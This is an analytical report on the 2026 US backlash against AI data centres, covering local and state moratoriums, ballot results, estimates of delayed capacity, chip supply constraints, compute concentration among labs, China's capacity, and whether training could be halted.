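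*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) says that large campuses in Texas, Indiana and Georgia produced recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All three writers work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. Texas and Georgia have since elected governors who promised to pause new construction.

A ban on new data centres leaves existing ones running, but developers can't keep up fivefold annual growth in training compute for long without new ones.

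### What opponents object to

Electricity bills are a leading complaint. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres to use about 20% of American electricity by 2035, up from just under 6% now. Residents fear that they will pay for the extra power lines. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, who found that voters raised utility bills and data centres "almost every time".

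Other complaints are about local effects. Fortune (2026) lists lost farmland, diesel generators, the constant hum of servers and the fear that wells will run dry. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that a Meta data centre uses roughly 10% of the water in Newton County, Georgia. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought pollution from xAI's data centre, and Capital B traces much of the national movement to that campaign.

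Secrecy has made the opposition worse. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) reports that only 28 of 377 companies had answered a Texas survey about the resources they used by June 2026. Officials in one Texas county had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it.

Some opponents of data centres are objecting to AI itself. At a Financial Times conference after the November elections, Vik Bajaj, who co-leads the AI start-up Prometheus, said the industry had spent two years telling people that AI would take their jobs. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, wondered whether data centres were the tangible part of AI that people could vote against, the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports. Paying for a power line won't help a company satisfy voters who fear losing their jobs to AI.

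Polls find majorities against local construction, though the wording varies.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Almost 75% of Americans oppose data centres near their homes |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | 75% oppose them in their communities |
| Economist/YouGov, 2026 | 61% oppose one in their community; 51% think data centres are bad for the country |
| Pew, 2026 | Six in ten would be uncomfortable with one in their area |
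| Ohio Northern University, October 2026 | 55% of Ohio adults oppose them in their communities |

The Gallup result comes from Prism (2026), Heatmap's from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), and the Pew and Ohio results from FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). *Data Centers Are Controversial, But It’s Not Stopping Construction* (Goreham, 2026) cites the Economist/YouGov poll. That poll's two questions are the most useful because they separate dislike of a local building from dislike of the industry. The answers to them differ by only ten percentage points, so nuisance to neighbours probably explains only part of the opposition.

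Voter support for data centres has also fallen quickly in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of big data centres. It dropped from 69% in 2023 to 35%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*.

### Local, state and federal moratoriums

At the end of June, Chang (2026) reported in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that US local governments had passed more than 300 bans and moratoriums on data centres since 2023, most of them in 2026. A month earlier, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had cited a count of just over 54. Part of the difference must come from what each count includes, but the number of bans and moratoriums also rose very quickly. Goreham puts the number for the first seven months of 2026 at 249.

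Many of these moratoriums are short. Oakland's lasts 45 days, according to myMotherLode's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, and those in North Carolina run from several months to a year. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over about the same period, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

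States can do more than towns because they issue environmental permits and oversee the grid. In July, New York's governor paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium. In October, Oregon stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

Texas matters most because it is the largest market. Its grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving large new data centre connections in August, and the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits on 21 September. McEntush, whose employer invests in technology companies, attributes the pause mainly to the queue for grid connections and partly to the coming election. Requests for large connections had grown from 63 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026, more than five times the state's record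 demand. Many came from developers who had no customers and applied at several sites for the same project. The pause therefore looks like public backlash but is partly an attempt to work out which projects are real.

Governor Greg Abbott lost re-election in November, and the regulator resumed issuing permits two weeks later. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the legislature passes protections for residents. ERCOT continued its hold into December and was due to report on its audit by 10 December. The state's utility regulator was due to meet a week later.

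Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March. It would stop new AI data centre construction nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that few expected it to advance. Democrats have since won both chambers, but President Trump supports the industry and could veto it. A bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades has much broader support and passed a House committee 52 to 0 in July.

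### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after officials had counted all 41. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of under a thousand people, which rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects.

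Other totals differ mostly because of when people counted and what they included. The New Republic reported at least 33 victories for limits the day after the vote, and El Cronista reported 38. FOX 2 Detroit cites a consulting firm's total of 44, which probably includes measures that others classified differently. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) covers the whole year and reports that 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. Arkansas and North Dakota had scheduled further votes for 1 and 15 December.

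The votes on data centres in ten states were local, one state's only measure failed, and many of the measures were not bans. The New Republic was therefore wrong to say in a headline that all ten states had voted to ban data centres. The most common type of measure, especially in the Midwest, capped a data centre's power demand at about 25 megawatts, while others imposed pauses of around 180 days. A 25-megawatt cap still rules out the campuses that frontier laboratories want. Meta's planned campus in Piqua, Ohio, where voters also removed the mayor, would need 56 times that much power.

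The races for governor could affect far more capacity. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* found that nine states with 158.6 GW of planned capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Most of the winners described these pauses as temporary.

### How much building the pauses delay

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to add more than 50 GW of data centre capacity worldwide in 2027, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Over 24 GW of the expected capacity, on 40 campuses, was at an advanced stage of construction by October. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 GW to be added, though he described this as a hunch. Even if he is right, a ban passed now could stop little of it, because almost that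 much is already well under way.

Capacity due in 2027 is less certain. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) report that builders had started roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 largest state markets. They expect another 62.2 GW across the United States in 2028, but builders had not started most of it.

Cleanview's figure of 41% is easy to misread because many planned data centres will never be built. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy expects developers to build 121 GW of the 300 GW they have announced for 2027–2030. Only 16% of that expected capacity, or about 19 GW, still needs approval. The table compares estimates of what the pauses delay, including one from Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

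| Source | Restrictions considered | Capacity delayed or affected |
|---|---|---|
| Barkin and colleagues, for September | Local restrictions covering about 20 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Tom's Hardware, October | Local moratoriums covering about 21 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Cleanview, November | Local ballot measures | At least 1.6–1.9 GW |
| Rystad Energy, November | National total with no new Texas pause | About 1 GW |
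| Rystad Energy, November | Texas pause until September 2027 | About 3 GW |
| Rystad Energy, November | Pauses extended by another year | Over 10 GW |

The September and October estimates both come from SemiAnalysis, so they are not independent. All the firms in the table sell data to the industry or its investors, who may prefer to hear that building will continue. But the firms would also lose customers if their forecasts were badly wrong.

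Most local moratoriums have delayed little because they applied to few real projects. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found four Indiana counties that had imposed moratoriums without having any data centres. Maine's vetoed statewide ban would have covered less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity. Where moratoriums are imposed in places with real projects, many of those projects already have approvals that state law protects, or won't need the suspended permit until after the moratorium ends.

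A longer pause in Texas would have a larger effect, but would still reduce the national total only slightly. Rystad Energy estimates that extending the pauses by a year would leave the country with about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a loss of 4%. If training compute fell in the same proportion, the loss would equal about nine days of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030, so this would delay growth rather than change its long-term rate. Its estimates assume that agencies start issuing permits again about two months after a pause ends. If they took six to eight months, the shorter Texas pause would delay about 7 GW instead of 3 GW.

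### Shortages of power and equipment

Slow construction delays far more capacity than moratoriums do. Rystad Energy forecasts 72 GW of capacity for 2027–28 and expects nearly a third of it, close to 24 GW, to open after its planned year. That is about eight times what the shorter Texas pause would delay.

Delays were common before most of the moratoriums existed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had run late. Sightline, the research firm that produced the figure, had found only nine cancellations.

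Knuhtsen and colleagues describe what holds projects up:

- A new grid connection can take 7–10 years in some metropolitan areas.
- Many essential pieces of electrical equipment take more than a year to arrive, and one transformer part takes three to five years.
- Inexperienced developers promise impossible dates. One company in New Jersey planned to deliver its first 50 megawatts in four months and took ten or eleven.

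Opposition can turn these shortages into much longer delays. Developers who can't get a grid connection often build gas plants on site, which need air permits that opponents can challenge and governors can withhold. Oracle planned two gas plants for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. The state received about 7,155 comments on the applications and ordered a public hearing. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but those still needed a new gas pipeline, and another state agency refused to let it cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Opposition might have delayed the plants, but the campus might not have needed them without the power shortage, so it makes little sense to attribute the whole delay to either.

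Chip supply could become the next limit on computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of new chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues warn that memory and processors may be the tightest constraint in 2027–28. If there aren't enough chips to fill the finished data centres, a moratorium that delays a few more won't reduce training.

### When a ban could first reduce training

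Planning and building a data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of land, so a ban on new projects acts slowly. Suppose Congress permanently banned construction of new data centres from January 2027, but let developers finish those already under construction. Rystad Energy's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect.

Developers had announced about 109 GW of data centre capacity for 2027–28, and about half of that, 55 GW, was already under construction. Without a ban, Rystad expects developers to add 72 GW in 2027–28 and 49 GW over the following two years. It forecasts a total of 177 GW at the end of 2029, which implies that the country has about 80 GW now, if the 49 GW is spread evenly over 2029 and 2030.

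| End of year | Expected capacity, GW | With no new starts, GW | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| 2028 | 152 | 135 | 11% |
| 2030 | 201 | 135 | 33% |

The shortfall would begin in late 2027 and become substantial in 2028. The largest training runs may last up to nine months, so the first models trained on noticeably less computing than planned would probably appear in late 2028 or 2029. SemiAnalysis expects much more building in 2028 than Rystad does, which would imply a larger shortfall but not a much earlier one.

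Even a complete ban on new data centres would not immediately cap training compute. Owners could replace old chips with newer ones that do more work per watt, and frontier laboratories could rent capacity from other users. Analysts disagree about whether the laboratories would use scarce chips for training or for serving customers.

A similar calculation applies to chip sales. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add about 38 GW in 2027 and 62.2 GW in 2028, an increase of 1.6 times. For the total computing power of chips sold each year to keep growing 2.5-fold, each watt added in 2028 will have to support about 1.5 times as much computing as in 2027. If pauses held the 2028 additions to 38 GW, the same improvement in chips would allow only 1.5-fold growth that year, unless buyers abroad bought the remaining chips.

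Holding construction to that level would mean stopping about 24 GW. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues estimated that roughly 30 GW of 2028 capacity was in states where at least one candidate for governor backed a pause. Candidates who backed one then lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, according to Cleanview. To stop 24 GW, those who won would have to block nearly all data centre construction in their states through most of 2028, and none has promised that.

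Opposition could hurt one laboratory much earlier than the country as a whole. Cleanview reports that all of OpenAI's planned capacity is in states whose new governors backed a pause. In the week of the election, OpenAI was considering slowing the growth of its computing capacity, according to *Data center USA, moratorie meno temute* on the Italian site TecnoAndroid. A laboratory that expects a shortage may change its training plans long before it runs out of capacity.

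### The fall in AI shares

MacCarthy and Klaus report that technology shares lost about $3 trillion in value in early November. On 5 November, two days after the election, Trump blamed the fall on the Democrats' victory. The timing is consistent with his explanation, and Abbott's loss in Texas gave investors new information, since few people had expected it.

But AI shares had already been falling before the election. In mid-October, around the time of Gartner's gloomy forecast of AI revenue, shares in the data centre company CoreWeave fell 17%. Shares in two similar companies, Nebius and Iren, also fell. MacCarthy and Klaus therefore blame overinvestment more than the election.

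The estimates of delayed capacity partly support them. A loss of a few gigawatts, most of which will open later, can't justify a fall of $3 trillion. A shortage of new data centres should also make finished ones more valuable, and National Law Review reports that this may already be happening. Investors could still have feared something worse than construction pauses, such as new federal rules on AI products.

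The October falls show that doubts about returns came first, but not how much of the November fall they caused. Investors who were already nervous may have needed only one more piece of bad news to sell. Anthropic has reduced the valuation it is seeking in its share sale from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion, which is consistent with either explanation. If AI spending drops in 2027, people could blame the election, much as they blamed Three Mile Island for a fall in reactor orders that began before the accident.

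### The arguments over moratoriums

Supporters of moratoriums mostly argue that communities need time. Ruddock describes towns that could not find out how much water or power a company would use until after it had built its data centre. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) accepts this argument only if governments use the pause to gather data and work with companies and residents, because otherwise they will be in the same position when the moratorium expires.

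The analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom MacCarthy and Klaus cite, argues that if companies are planning far more data centres than their customers will pay for, a backlash that stops the surplus "might save them from themselves". This depends on opponents stopping the surplus projects, but local voters choose which projects to oppose by location.

The main argument against an effect on capacity is that developers will build elsewhere. In Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, two North Carolina legislators predict that projects will go to Virginia or overseas and that the state will lose jobs and tax revenue. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote and refile it in a friendlier county. It is harder to judge whether projects would move abroad, where there is also opposition. *The great data centre slowdown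 has begun* (Khanna, 2026) reports protests in 15 European countries and resistance in Chile, India, Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia.

If blocked projects do move elsewhere, local moratoriums will hurt the places that pass them without slowing AI much. Goreham, who supports the industry, thinks this is already happening, because American spending on data centre construction rose 75% in the year to August. But most of that money went to projects planned before the 2026 moratoriums, so it is too early to judge the moratoriums' effect from spending.

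In response to the opposition, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have said they will stop asking local governments to sign confidentiality agreements, and more than 200 companies have signed a voluntary pledge to keep their power costs off household bills. TecnoAndroid reports that Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said one newly elected Democratic governor who had campaigned on data centres had already asked for a meeting because they did not want to lose the jobs.

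Rystad Energy expects the lasting change to be in the price of reserving grid capacity. From January 2027, Virginia will require new data centre customers to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a one-gigawatt campus, the collateral would be up to $1.5 billion, or about 4% of the $38 billion construction cost. The 14-year commitment may be harder to meet than the collateral requirement, because AI developers often commit for shorter periods. For example, Anthropic's lease on its Google-designed chips lasts five years.

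## Few laboratories, several countries: who would carry on

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner. If a backlash stopped one laboratory, others could use its chips. If it stopped every American laboratory, training at the largest scale would continue only in other countries with enough chips.

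The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that train on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five best-supplied developers used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip).

| Developer | Computing used, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
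| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks were running at the time. The share is about half if chips took six months to install instead of three.

### Whether concentration makes a halt easier

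A government that wanted to halt frontier training would have to deal with only a few companies. All five developers in the table are American, as are the five largest owners of chips. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, officials could order the owners to stop a training run even if the developer refused. The companies also share suppliers. Nvidia and Google design competing chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes both.

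On the other hand, some of these companies could pay for training through a long slump. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and would keep most of it if nobody bought an AI model. They also have chips they could reassign to training. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used less than half. If Google gave DeepMind all of them, DeepMind's computing would grow about 2.5-fold, or seven months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. To do that, Google would have to turn away its cloud customers and switch off the systems that choose advertisements, so in practice it would hand over much less.

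A company with a large older business also has more to lose by defying voters. Regulators angry about an AI accident could threaten Google's search engine or Meta's advertising, whereas Anthropic has only its AI business to protect. So Google and Meta might not want to continue, even though they could afford to.

Large firms can also influence governments. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for exports of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia sold to China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that by July Nvidia had announced it would get the licences. This is fairly good evidence of influence, but few voters were following the decision. After a serious accident, politicians would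 have to weigh a company's losses against public anger.

### China's computing capacity

China is the only country besides the United States with a large share of frontier training. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database. That database has many gaps, but no third country seems close.

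Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the site through satellite images, using signs such as whether the cooling tower fans are turning.

| Date | H100-equivalents at Horinger | Power for computing, megawatts |
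|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026, projected | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028, projected | 141,000 | 351 |

Capacity at Horinger more than quadrupled in 14 months, but Epoch expects it to grow by only about a third in the 14 months after December 2026. The site is still large enough for serious training. The largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Horinger's chips can perform about 8 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a second, if that is half their 8-bit speed, as is usual. If they achieved a quarter of this in practice, a run as large as Grok 4's would take:

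5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.25 × 8 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

That is slightly longer than the nine months Epoch considers the economic limit for a training run. The estimate assumes Huawei would give the whole site to one model. So China's best-documented site for domestic chips could roughly match a record xAI set in 2025.

Horinger provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 920 for the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though the two power figures may not count the same equipment. China can partly make up for this with more electricity, but only if it has enough chips to use it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, but a group of mostly wealthy democracies as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

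Chip supply is the larger problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. That is more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

Even Huawei's output has relied on foreign parts. Its main chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much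 of this memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese developers have mostly trained on foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. This may be changing, as the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

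### The lag in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Goujon and colleagues judge the two countries to be at parity in models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about as far behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that they trail closed models by six to seven months on tests of hacking ability. The best open-weight model on those tests is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

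The gap in spending is wider. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That figure probably exaggerates China's overall disadvantage, because those two companies are small and have far less money than Alibaba and ByteDance. But even at Alibaba, Lin Junyang, technical lead of its Qwen models, called the difference in computing scale China's most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

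One way to keep up with less computing power is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to the stronger model, so if an accident forced American companies to withdraw their products, Chinese developers would lose competitors but also a source of training data.

### Export controls and building abroad

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. It now requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

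The most advanced American AI chip that China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Conflicting rules may also have put buyers off, since a company that obeyed both the American and Chinese governments could hardly use an H200 anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that American regulators let Chinese customers use H200s only inside China, while the Chinese government has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

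If towns at home refused its data centres, an American developer could still move training to its own site in Malaysia, because the exemption for American companies lets it send chips there without a licence. A local company would need one. South-East Asia is therefore more useful as extra capacity for American firms than as a base for an independent foreign programme, and the United States could withdraw the exemption if it wanted to stop training there.

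Residents of these countries may also object if data centres move there. Khanna found resistance to data centres in several places, including Malaysia and Indonesia, which are both on the licence list.

The Gulf states have money and energy, and their governments want data centres. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. But the campus depends on American permission to import chips. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* also cites a report for the research organisation GovAI, in which Amelia Michael estimates that the United States keeps structural advantages over the United Arab Emirates in building data centres. Emirati residents have little freedom to protest, so a lack of visible opposition would be weak evidence that they approve.

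### If the leader stopped

How long the world record for training compute would stand still depends on how far behind the next developer is and how fast it is growing. If the leader's largest run used R times as much compute as its rival's, and the rival's runs grow by a factor r each year, the rival reaches the old record after:

t = ln R ÷ ln r years

Suppose the leader stopped, and the rival had a fifth of its training compute and grew 2.5-fold a year:

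ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.76 years, or about 21 months

After that, the record would rise 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, so growth would be slower as well as delayed. Three years after the leader stopped, the record would be 3.1 times its starting level, compared with 125 times if the leader had continued at fivefold growth.

Developers publish too little about training compute for R and r to be measured directly, so the table uses total compute, spending and the size of individual sites instead.

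| Who stops | Who continues | Gap, R | Rival's yearly growth, r | Months until the old record falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in the example | Rival in the example | 5 | 2.5 | 21 |
| OpenAI | Google DeepMind | 1.10 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 1.46 | 4 | 3 |
| All American developers | A Chinese developer | 10 | 2.5 | 30 |
| All American developers | A Chinese developer, growing more slowly | 10 | 1.9 | 43 |
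| Colossus 2 | Horinger | 14 | 2.5 | 35 |

The first two gaps come from Epoch's estimates for December 2025, and the gap of 10 comes from comparing Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai. The growth rates are rougher. Epoch can't measure DeepMind's growth, so the 3 is the growth of the world's stock of AI chips. The 4 is the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing. For China, the 2.5 is the worldwide growth in the computing power of new chips, and the 1.9 is the growth from 2025 to 2026 in the number of chips Huawei makes.

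If a backlash stopped only OpenAI, the record would probably keep rising at nearly its old rate. DeepMind may already have had more computing power than OpenAI, since Epoch's intervals for the two overlap. Cloud companies would also look for new customers for the chips OpenAI had rented, most obviously its rivals. A substantial slowdown would probably require stopping several laboratories at once.

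A halt across the whole United States could keep the record for training compute from rising for two to four years. Chinese developers would match the best American models in ability sooner, after about seven months, if they continued at their usual pace. They could be slower once they had no leader to copy.

The American chips would also still exist. Their owners would be paying for idle machines and would press the government to let foreign customers use them. If the government agreed, Chinese developers could catch up much sooner than the table indicates. But a government that had halted training at home because it was dangerous would have a good reason to refuse.

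### Rivalry after an accident

Many people expect that neither the American nor the Chinese government would halt training even after a serious accident, because neither would want the other to take the lead. American officials have repeatedly talked this way. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in November he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

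But the rivalry argument is weaker if the rival is far behind. In the same interview, Bessent said China's chip industry was "probably many years behind". If so, the US would lose little of its lead in computing by pausing for a few months. Its lead in models is much shorter, and at its narrowest was four months. Rivalry is therefore some reason to avoid a halt of half a year or more, but a much weaker reason to avoid one of a few weeks, such as OpenAI's.

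The reply to the rivalry argument is that an accident could frighten both governments into agreeing on limits. They have at least begun to talk. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed to a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

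Bessent expected that exchange to cover methods of testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump said he and Xi both wanted minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

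None of these reported commitments limits training or gives either side a way to check whether the other is complying. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

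The Chernobyl accident frightened governments on both sides of the Cold War, and within five months they had adopted a convention that required them to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but they did not agree to stop building reactors. The US–China incident channel is a similar kind of agreement, reached without a disaster. A disaster might push the two governments further, but one could also blame the other and decide that its own laboratories were safer.

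An agreement to limit training would be easier to check than many arms agreements, because frontier training needs very large data centres and Epoch can already track some of them from satellite images. But the images can't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would need access to the sites or their records, and neither government has offered that access.

### One chip supply chain

France, South Korea and China kept building reactors after American orders stopped, without needing American permission for each one. Work on modified crops was even easier to continue abroad, because seeds reproduce and plant scientists in many countries know how to modify crops. Frontier AI training depends much more on a few companies in a few countries. ASML, a Dutch company, makes almost all of the advanced machines that print circuits onto chips. TSMC uses them to make chips for Nvidia and Google,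 and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. The American government could therefore slow an AI programme abroad in a way it never could have slowed French reactor building.

Foreign programmes could also suffer even without new export controls. American companies buy most of the world's AI chips, and their orders help pay for new factories and better designs. If a backlash ended those orders, developers in Europe or the Gulf would have cheap chips for a while but might wait longer for improved ones. South Korea's reactor builders did not depend on American utilities in this way.

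Anyone with enough computing power can copy and run a finished open-weight model, so people in other countries would keep using it even if nobody trained a larger one.

China is trying to build a complete chip supply chain of its own, which would make it more like the countries that kept building reactors, but it is still far from having one. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that when SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, used a fairly advanced process, fewer than half of its chips worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.
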